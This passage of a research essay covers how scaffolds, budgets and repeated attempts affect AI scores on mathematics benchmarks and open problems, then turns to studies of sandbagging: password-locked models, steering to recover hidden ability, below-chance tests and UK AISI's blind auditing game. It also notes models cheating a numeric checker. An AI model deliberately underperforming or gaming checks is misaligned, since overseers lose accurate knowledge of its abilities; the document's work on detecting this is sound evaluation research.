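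OpenAI's two settings don't fit either description of overfitting. They contain nothing about puzzles, and OpenAI uses them for every customer of ChatGPT and its coding agent. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said companies could use general settings available to everyone, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. Different companies would then use different settings, which he considered tolerable if they reported the settings and the cost.

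ARC Prize later ran the comparison itself with a newer model and non-public games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, and for an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
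| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. A company with a stake in the result ran the July experiment, so it matters that the benchmark's owner found the same thing. The small differences within the right-hand column are not meaningful, because ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages.

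The left-hand column is more interesting. A tester using the standard harness would conclude that GPT-6 Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games, but with the adapter it needs hardly any. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so the effect of even a well-defined change in elicitation can depend on reasoning effort. The model also did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

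ARC Prize now reports both results with separate labels. It says one shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the other shows how well each model performs with the features its developer built for it.

Summarising helped in both the puzzle and poem experiments, although their results appear to conflict. The model did better in the puzzle experiment when it remembered more, and in the poem experiment when the software kept wiping its conversation. However, the poem scaffolds passed on a summary and all the data, while the puzzle harness discarded the conclusions and kept a long list of moves. A model seems to need its earlier findings in a short form, and the full record of how it reached them can get in the way.

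### Helper agents and a library on OEIS Open

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, ran a comparable test on real open problems and found no effect. The paper's benchmark contains 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number sequences to which anyone can propose entries. One conjecture was that 43 is the largest number k that uses at most two different digits in every base from 3 to k − 1. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

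The basic agent is a loop in which the model can run commands, edit files and check how much time and money it has left, with Lean and some mathematical software installed. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the full set, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

Adamczewski then tried two additions on a random subset of 100 conjectures, with $200 for each. One gave the model helper agents, a lasting memory, a to-do list and longer instructions. The other gave it 476,000 mathematics papers to search offline. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all results with and without the additions fell between 36% and 41%. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 28% or 29%.

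This rules out a doubling of the score, but not a modest gain. With 100 conjectures and a success rate near 40%, the standard error of each score is about 5 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because each run used the same conjectures, and three models showed the same pattern. Still, the test would probably have missed a true gain of 3 points. Adamczewski found that the success rate rises by roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in spending, so a scaffold that added 3 points would reach the same success rate at about half the cost, which would be well worth having.

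A library might not help here for two other reasons. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references, so there may be little to look up. The papers also stop at 2022, and the models had presumably learned much of that literature in training. Adamczewski and Bloom kept both additions for their harder set of Erdős problems, in case later models make better use of them.

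A second comparison on these conjectures shows a larger difference but is weaker evidence about scaffolds, because the model also changed. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports an earlier attempt at the same 492 conjectures with a far more elaborate system. The system keeps a population of partial proofs, has models mutate and rank them, and passes single steps to a specialised prover. It resolved 44 conjectures (9%), while Adamczewski's plain loop resolved 147 with Opus 4.8 at a similar cost per success. DeepMind's system ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out about three months before Opus 4.8. DeepMind's own comparison is more informative. A basic loop of a model and a proof checker could repeat the system's successes on Erdős problems, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

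The benchmark's absolute scores may be too high, because nobody checked all the Lean statements. One solved conjecture is that a sequence matches another in a published figure, but the Lean version defines the second sequence in terms of the first, which makes the claim trivially true. Errors like this should affect all versions of the agent about equally.

### When a scaffold does matter

These null results concern additions to an agent that could already run Lean and read its error messages. Removing those abilities had a large effect in *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in Lean. Two models solved 163 and 148 of 230 problems as agents, but only 6 and 3 without the loop of tools and repeated turns. In a smaller test with 72 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 and a Gemini model solved 1 when they kept the loop but got no feedback from Lean. With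 the feedback, the totals were between 36 and 45.

The same benchmark compares two complete scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 tried 341 problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, and again with the benchmark's plain loop, with up to $200 per problem each time. Both scaffolds solved 198 problems and neither solved 110. Claude Code alone solved 20 and the plain loop alone solved 13. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 13 would happen about 30% of the time, so there's no real sign of a difference. Together they solved 231, but running the same scaffold twice would probably give a similar gain over a single run.

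*Turing Agent* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It looks at OpenAI's October collection of AI-written results, in which 22 of 121 problems in theoretical computer science lacked a complete Lean proof. A carefully designed harness completed some of the proofs that earlier AI efforts had left unfinished, which *Turing Agent* attributes to how the harness coordinates the work. That's plausible here because the argument already exists and the remaining work is long and divides into many pieces. The result is weaker evidence about finding an argument in the first place. The earlier efforts may also have had less money or older models.

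Controlled tests on research mathematics itself are still rare and small. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports one with GPT-5.6 Sol. Five agents worked on ten research tasks, and each version of the system had one component removed or replaced:

- With a simple notebook in place of a structured record of established facts, they solved eight.
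- Without the graph that tracked which ideas they had explored, they solved seven.
- When the agents checked their own proofs, they solved six.
- Without advice on strategy, they also solved six.

With ten tasks, scores of eight and six are statistically indistinguishable. The full system can't serve as the baseline either, because it used a different mix of agents and a different stopping rule. In the third version, the agents accepted seven of their own solutions, but one was excluded after a separate checker reviewed them. The resulting lower score is the better measure of ability.

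*Discover and Prove* (2026), which describes an open-source prover, suggests, however, that on easy problems, instructions to verify can make a model recheck its work too much and add noise to a solution it would have got right. On the problems where repeated checking did help, ten rounds produced nearly all of the gain.

### The olympiad pipeline of 2025

Checking had looked far more powerful a year earlier. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) tested it on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs. The model writes a solution, tries to improve it, and then acts as a strict grader that lists errors and gaps without fixing them. It then uses the list to revise the solution and grades it again. The pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes five checks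 in a row.

With this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. In an independent evaluation by MathArena, the same models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, although each had written 32 solutions to every problem and submitted the one it judged best. Huang and Yang report their result as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%, a small difference compared with the gain.

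The difference in compute budgets is a bigger concern. MathArena's models wrote 32 solutions per problem, while the pipeline ran as many rounds and restarts as it took to get a solution accepted, so some of the gain may come from test-time compute. But Huang and Yang give a good reason why more sampling couldn't have replaced the pipeline. Gemini 2.5 Pro could think for at most 32,768 tokens per query and nearly always used them all on the first draft. If a proof takes 60,000 tokens to find, 32 separate attempts of 32,768 tokens will all run out before finding it, whereas the pipeline let the model continue from where it had stopped.

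MathArena also ran the pipeline on a contest for university students that took place after the code was public. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have placed third among 434 human participants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed 92nd. This is the stronger of the two results because the problems were new and someone other than the pipeline's developers ran the test.

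At the time, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* took a similar view of weak olympiad scores, arguing that available models already had much of the ability needed to solve such problems and would probably need only minor improvements to do so. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced models with full marks on that year's olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Newer models can also think for far longer in a single query, which removes the limit that the pipeline worked around.

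*ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best ideas will generally start in outsiders' harnesses and end up inside the models, as step-by-step reasoning did. If so, we can't use a 2025 measurement to estimate how much checking would add to a 2026 model. It would also help explain why helper agents and long instructions added so little on OEIS Open.

### From poems and puzzles to open problems

The experiments suggest that a scaffold helps most when it gives a model something it needs, such as feedback from Lean, room to continue, or a record of what it has already found. Once the model has these, additional scaffolding has shown little measured benefit. A chat window often lacks some of them, so the elicitation gap for mathematics should be much larger when measured from a chat window than from a plain agent with Lean.

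The poem results on prompting are harder to apply to open math problems. Every poem gets a score, so the agent can see whether it's improving and the message can include how far it has to go, but a half-finished proof has no such score. The message was also true, while promising success on an open problem may lead the model to search for something that doesn't exist. And raising an agent's propensity only helps if the agent decides when to stop. The OEIS Open agent kept going until it solved the conjecture or hit a limit, usually the spending cap, so that part of the gap was closed from the start. Claude's early runs on the AES cipher were more like the poem task, because the model could give up.

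OEIS Open offers a way to test the feasibility message on real mathematics. One model settled some of its conjectures that another model could not. A tester could give these to the model that failed, with and without a sentence saying that another AI has settled the question for under $50. The sentence would be true, and it wouldn't reveal whether the conjecture holds. The models would have to predate the published solutions and work offline, as they did in the original runs.

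The findings about memory probably transfer best, since any run that lasts for days produces more text than a model can read at once. The AES run came to about a billion tokens, so its scaffold must have dropped or summarised nearly all of them. Doing this may not take much engineering, since the agents with the plain notebook solved more problems than the other three versions in the test on ten research tasks.

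## Benchmarks of open problems: fixed budgets and repeated attempts

Most public evidence that AI can solve open problems comes from announcements. Terence Tao criticises this evidence in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. He writes that people announce successes and not failures, and often omit how many attempts they made and how much compute they used. They may also omit how much they guided the model and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom treat these as four shortcomings and add a fifth. Hardly anyone gives different models the same problems, so it's unclear when AI first became able to solve them or which current model is best.

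Epoch AI's runs on the hypergraph problem are an exception to the fifth point, but they cover only one problem, which a model had already solved. A benchmark can address four of the five points by fixing the problems, budget and scaffold in advance, keeping people out of the runs and reporting every result. Adamczewski and Bloom also address contamination by using problems that nobody has solved.

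### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom chose 68 conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026. He looked for the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. For example, the Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every whole number n above 2, 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

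Each model gets one attempt per conjecture and must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. The attempt ends when the model succeeds, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours. The model has no network access, but it has a command line, mathematical software, and the helper agents and offline library that had made no difference on OEIS Open.

Adamczewski and Bloom first ran five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

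One of the two, number 126, concerns a set of n whole numbers and the primes that divide the sum of at least one pair of them. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in their first joint paper that there are always at least a constant times log n such primes, and Erdős later asked for a better bound. GPT-6 Astra proved that there are at least a constant times √n.

The other, number 74, concerns nearly bipartite graphs, whose points you can colour with two colours so that very few lines join points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that colouring such a graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour might still require infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours are enough if the graph is close enough to bipartite.

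Attempts could cost more than the $300 budget because OpenAI had not published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software counted spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to reach the limit had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices. The correction is imperfect because the model could see its remaining budget and paced its work for a budget larger than $300.

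It also excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and which he called perhaps his first serious problem. The problem is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if all their subsets have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and GPT-6 Astra showed that no fraction works. Counting this result would have raised the score to 4.4%. The same run would qualify if OpenAI halved its prices, so a score under a dollar budget depends partly on what companies charge.

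The scores alone don't show that GPT-6 Astra was better than any one of the other models. If two successes fell at random among two models' 136 attempts, both would go to the same model about half the time. But Adamczewski and Bloom also ran GPT-6 Astra many more times, often with larger budgets or a different agent setup. The table includes both these attempts and the benchmark run.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
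|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 every time for less than $300, while the other four models each failed in their only attempt. We should exclude its success in the benchmark run, because that success is why we looked at this problem. GPT-6 Astra then has five successes in five attempts, and the other models have none in four. Chance alone would produce this split less than 1% of the time. GPT-6 Astra is therefore probably better at this problem than the other four as a group, but one failure is little evidence about any one of them.

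The repeated solutions also vary. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. This is mild evidence against contamination, since a model reproducing a memorised proof would probably give the same one each time.

### Why the score understates ability

A model that has found a proof still has to write it in Lean, and the cost of doing so varies widely. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages, but Epoch AI reports that a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the original could cite. At ten tokens a line and $100 per million output tokens, roughly what the AES run cost Anthropic, writing those lines would cost about $1,200. A model that could reproduce the 18-page proof would therefore probably have failed under the rules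 of FrontierMath Erdős, unless it found a shorter way to prove the result in Lean.

The rules therefore favour problems with short, elementary solutions. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, turned out to have one. The conjecture says that if n is at least k, every graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected graph without cycles.

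GPT-6 Astra's proof takes a graph with n points and m lines and, for each of the n! orderings of the points, counts the lines that meet the first point. These counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!, because each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings and each line meets two points. The proof then shows by induction that if the graph does not contain a particular tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both expressions by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain the tree.

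The score also reflects a single scaffold, which has limits a working mathematician wouldn't face. Its library stops at 2022, and the model can't search the web. The model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, though mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer.

Later results suggest how far the 3% score could rise. On 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) as solved by someone. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which used a newer model, so the rise from 3% to 25% reflects both better elicitation and greater ability. Contamination doesn't explain the rise, because every model Epoch AI had run by then had a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before the first of these solutions.

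The solutions may not be 17 separate achievements either. Seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, and one new idea might settle several of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports a similar case, in which techniques related to those used on the unit distance problem solved other important problems within a few days. The benchmark also splits the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours you need to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always differ. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. A proof of one would settle all three and could add 4.4 points, more than GPT-6 Astra's whole score.

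### Why announcements overstate typical success

The unit distance and cycle double cover results show that a model solved each problem at least once, but readers may take them as typical of how the model does on hard problems. OpenAI's October release is a rare case that also reports how many problems were tried, and its success rate was about 9%. Leech and colleagues compare that rate with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become five times worse in between, so the earlier problems were probably easier or better suited to the model.

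If one company's success rate can vary that much with the choice of problems, a single announced solution is compatible with almost any success rate. An announcement can also overstate the number of problems solved. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawn proofs from the October release and 14 that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

### Other collections of open problems

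FrontierMath: Open Problems is meant to provide what Epoch AI calls a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. It counts a problem as solved once anyone has gotten an AI to solve it, at any cost, and doesn't give individual models a percentage score. In the notation used earlier for the elicitation gap, FrontierMath Erdős measures S(M, e) for one fixed method e, while Open Problems tracks something closer to the maximum over every model and method that anyone has tried.

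Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted three AI solutions on 31 July, when the collection grew to 50 problems. On 12 August, Epoch AI provisionally marked another problem, constructing a Hadamard matrix of order 668, as solved by AI. Such a matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic had reported the solution and credited three people and Claude.

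Until September, Epoch AI credited every solution to either AI or humans. It then added the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve autonomously, and suggested counting these as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories. Relabeling can therefore change the number of solutions credited to AI even when no new problems have been solved.

The collection also changes. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers were unreliable. One asked for a surface with many singularities, and the other for an algorithm that recognises knots you can untie by changing one crossing. It also removed the hypergraph problem that month because it was too minor. In March it had removed another problem because a solution would not have been publishable in its own right, and that problem also has an AI-generated solution.

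Each decision may have been right, but together they can bias the count. People look more closely at a problem after AI has solved it. If solved problems are removed for being too minor while equally minor unsolved problems remain, the collection will understate AI's success.

In June Epoch AI also stopped showing failed attempts on its website. Readers can still see which problems remain unsolved, but not which models have failed on them, so the collection is less useful for comparing models. Companies also differ in their access to the verifiers. Epoch AI sells this access, and so far only OpenAI has bought it. With a verifier, a company can make thousands of attempts and keep any that pass, without an expert reading the rest.

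HorizonMath, a benchmark of 101 problems, also uses programs to check answers. Some of its problems ask for a closed form, which is an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only calculate as a decimal. A solved example is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which equals 1.644934… and has the closed form π²/6. The program checks whether the model's formula matches the known digits. As Adamczewski and Bloom explain, a model could cheat by writing the digits into its formula or calculating them numerically, so HorizonMath uses another model to reject such answers. A formula that passes both checks is still a conjecture until somebody proves it.

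Google DeepMind ran its proof-search system on all 353 statements about Erdős problems that an open-source library then contained. The system resolved nine, or 2.5%. Those nine statements come from only seven problems, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously solved. Whether one of the others counts as solved depends on what "density" means in the question, and for another the system solved only a variant. The 2.5% is not comparable to GPT-6 Astra's 3%, partly because the 353 statements were simply those that contributors had formalized, whereas Bloom picked his 68 for difficulty.

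First Proof's problems differ from all of these because mathematicians have already solved them, so each is sure to have a fairly short solution. Tao cites the second round as an evaluation under controlled conditions. The organisers ran four systems themselves, using models publicly available by 28 May 2026, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. The best model got six or seven right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

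First Proof (2026) also published costs for its third round, in October. GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten right by itself for $36. ProofCouncil, which pairs an author with a critic, got nine right with the same model for $1,888. In the second round, ProofCouncil had got seven right for $3,200, and the OpenAI model had got five right for $117.

First Proof concludes that extra compute can significantly improve on a single query to GPT-6 Astra. That may be true, but with ten problems, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. The scaffold also cost 52 times as much as the single query, so a fairer comparison would be with 52 runs of the bare model. Someone would then have to pick the best of the 52 answers without an answer key, and a good critic might be worth the money for that task.

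GPT-6 Astra scored 70% on First Proof's problems at under $4 each and 3% on Bloom's at up to $300 each. First Proof's problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, and the model could write its own in ordinary language. Bloom's were unsolved, and the model had to write its solutions in Lean.

### Repeated attempts on FrontierMath

A test with one attempt per problem can miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. Before benchmarks of open problems existed, Epoch AI studied this on the original FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers. Most answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so a lucky guess is unlikely. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 attempts by GPT-5 at each of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part of the benchmark.

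| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 (29%) | |
| 2 | 101 (35%) | 16 |
| 4 | 114 (39%) | 13 |
| 8 | 123 (43%) | 9 |
| 16 | 130 (45%) | 7 |
| 32 | 134 (46%) | 4 |

With the same 29% chance on every problem, GPT-5 would have solved about 75% of them in four runs and practically all in 32. The results level off because the problems differ in difficulty.

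Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and let q = (1 − p)^k be the chance that k attempts all fail. The chance that 2k attempts all fail is q², so doubling the attempts raises the chance of solving the problem by q − q². This gain is largest, at 1/4, when q = 1/2, which happens when p is about 0.7/k. The gain is smaller when p is much higher, because the first k attempts have probably solved the problem already, and when p is much lower, because another k attempts will probably fail too.

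Each doubling therefore mostly adds problems from one band of difficulty. Going from 16 runs to 32, for example, mainly adds problems that the model solves about 4% of the time. If each band had half the success rate of the one before and all bands contained the same number of problems, every doubling would add that number, and pass@k would rise linearly with the logarithm of k. Epoch AI mentions evidence of this pattern on other benchmarks. On FrontierMath the gains shrank from 16 problems to 4, which suggests that the harder bands contained fewer and fewer problems that GPT-5 could solve at all.

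Epoch AI extrapolated that the share of problems GPT-5 solved would level off below 50% however often it tried. As a check, Epoch AI picked ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each 100 more times, and it solved none. GPT-5 could still have a small chance of solving them. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

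Pooling different models helped more than repeating one. In 127 runs of various models, 165 of the 290 problems (57%) were solved at least once. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by at least two groups. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group did, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only model that could search the web, solved 14. Web search would probably have helped GPT-5 more than another 32 attempts.

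The 70% limit in the title applied to the models of October 2025, and newer models soon changed the results on Tier 4, the 48 hardest problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of them in each of two runs and eight across both. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, two such runs would have solved about 11. At that point, all models together had solved nine.

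By March 2026, according to Epoch AI, the total was 20. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of Tier 4, the same share as one run of GPT-5.4 Pro. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. A tester's conclusion in 2025 that the remaining problems were beyond AI would have held for GPT-5 but not for models released within a year.

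### Repeated attempts on open problems

GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath Erdős show an even sharper split between problems. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems it solved, and in none of its 172 attempts at 56 others. Grouping the problems this way exaggerates the split a little, because a single success puts a problem in the first group. Still, if the model had a 2% chance of success on each of those 172 attempts, it would have had a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, so its chance per attempt was probably below 2% for most of the 56.

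A few of the problems the model never solved could be much easier than their record suggests. With about three attempts per problem, the model would still fail every attempt about 30% of the time on a problem it has a one-in-three chance of solving each time.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000. This is correct for someone who would accept a solution to any of the 68 conjectures, but only for the first pass through the list. On a second pass, the same model would probably solve problems 74 and 126 again, and the next $20,000 might yield nothing new. All the attempts cost over $220,000 and solved five conjectures, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture.

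The calculation is different for someone who wants one particular problem solved. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of solving it in each $300 attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability 0.98^k. For a 90% chance of success, this has to fall to 0.1, so

k = ln 0.1 / ln 0.98 ≈ 113.97.

That means 114 attempts, which would cost $34,200. A benchmark that allows one attempt would record a failure 98% of the time, even though spending $34,200 would very probably produce a solution.

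In practice, nobody knows the success rate beforehand. Suppose it is equally likely to be 4% or zero. The first attempt still has a 2% chance of success, but 114 attempts now have only about a 50% chance, and further attempts add almost nothing. After 114 failures, which would cost $34,200, you could be about 99% sure that the rate was zero.

Separate attempts also start without the findings of earlier ones. Each of Anthropic's two main cryptanalysis results cost roughly $100,000, enough for 333 attempts at $300 each. If a single attempt had at least a 0.7% chance of solving a problem, that many independent attempts would have at least a 90% chance of solving it. But the AES run carried its findings forward for days before Claude had the key idea, and it's quite possible that no $300 attempt would have got that far.

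The Erdős results show the same issue on a smaller scale. GPT-6 Astra's only solution to problem 571 cost $617. If every solution to it costs about that much, no number of $300 attempts will solve the problem. A lucky attempt may be cheaper, though, since the cost of solving problem 74 varied almost sixfold.

Results from a budget of $300 per problem are therefore a poor guide to what a laboratory could do with $100,000. We would need to know how the success rate changes with the budget per attempt and with the number of attempts, which Adamczewski and Bloom hope somebody will measure. OpenAI's chart shows the effect of compute on a single problem, the unit distance problem. Giving one model 114 attempts at each of the 68 conjectures would cost up to $2.3 million, and most of that would probably be spent on problems the model can't solve. A cheaper option would be to choose ten of the conjectures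 at random beforehand and make 114 attempts at each, for at most $342,000.

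## Experiments in which the hidden ability is known

GPT-6 Astra never solved most of Bloom's conjectures, and nobody knows how many of them it could solve with better elicitation. Similarly, a tester who raises an ordinary model's score from 30% to 60% can't tell how much of the elicitation gap is left, because the model might be able to reach 65% or 95%. To measure how well elicitation methods work, researchers need a model whose ability they already know. They make one by deliberately hiding some of a capable model's ability.

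### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the design. They fine-tuned a model to answer well when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The score with the password gives them a target, so they can calculate the share of the hidden ability that a method e recovers:

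R = (S(M, e) − S(M, e₀)) / (S(M, password) − S(M, e₀)).

For example, if the locked model scores 30% by default, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation, R is 75%.

The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked performance in the other areas.

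The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model scored higher than that model but often far below its own score with the password, however many demonstrations it saw. This is a concern when testing very capable models, because testers may not be able to write demonstrations as good as the models' best work.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to recognise and reward correct answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability in programming and code explanations. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model, which was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, produced too few correct answers to reward.

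The same difficulty would arise with open problems. Lean can check a proof, but a model that never finds a correct one gets no reward. Training on solved problems might help, since unlocking a model's ability in one area of mathematics also unlocked it in others, but nobody has tested this on a model whose research-level ability was deliberately locked.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods, including steering, which changes a network's internal activity while it runs. The study tested password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, whose internal activity is disrupted by a different kind of training. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden ability in that study, but steering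 could not. Only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

Le and colleagues then got steering to work on multiple-choice questions. The version that had failed pushes the network's activity in a chosen direction. Theirs sets the activity's position along that direction to the value measured when the model answers honestly. This recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in eleven password-locked models. Values above 100% mean the model did slightly better than with the password. On three of the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

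Their explanation is that the lock works like a switch. In one small model, the activity was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero moved it only 29% of the way and recovered 26% of the gap. A tester who tried only that setting could have concluded that steering doesn't work, when the setting was too weak.

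However, the method needs a few examples of the same model both answering honestly and underperforming. In these experiments the honest examples came from using the password, so a tester who cannot get the model to perform at all would have none to use. The examples don't always have to cover the subject being tested, since a direction found with school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. But locks created by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each needed a different direction, and the method failed on circuit-broken models.

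### Sandbagging and giving up

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* emphasises that a sandbagging model does poorly on a test on purpose. A model that gives up because it treats a task as impossible, as Claude seems to have done at first with the AES cipher, may get the same score for a different reason. Telling such a model that the task is feasible may help, but there is no reason to expect this to work on a model that already knows it can do the task and is failing on purpose.

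*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies to AI models a test that clinical psychologists use to detect people faking memory or thinking problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions will score about what guessing would give, so someone who scores well below that must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests.

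One model that Le and colleagues trained would fail this test badly. It answered 85% of questions correctly in normal use but only 4% when the prompt suggested an evaluation. But a model can also underperform by guessing or imitating a weaker model, and then its score isn't suspiciously low. When told to underperform, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

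The test does not work for open problems, because guessing almost never produces a proof, so a model that honestly fails also scores zero. There is little evidence so far that sandbagging explains such zeros. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, reports that UK AISI had found that models could sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. That finding dates from December 2025, before the models that solved most of the problems described here.

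### Blind tests by UK AISI

In the password experiments, the researchers knew which models had a lock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which UK AISI and its partners removed that advantage. A red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three harmless, and a blue team had to work out which were which. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

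Both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises, and only when the prompt listed its tools in the usual format.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It correctly classified one of the five models, fewer than coin flips would on average. It was more than 90% confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

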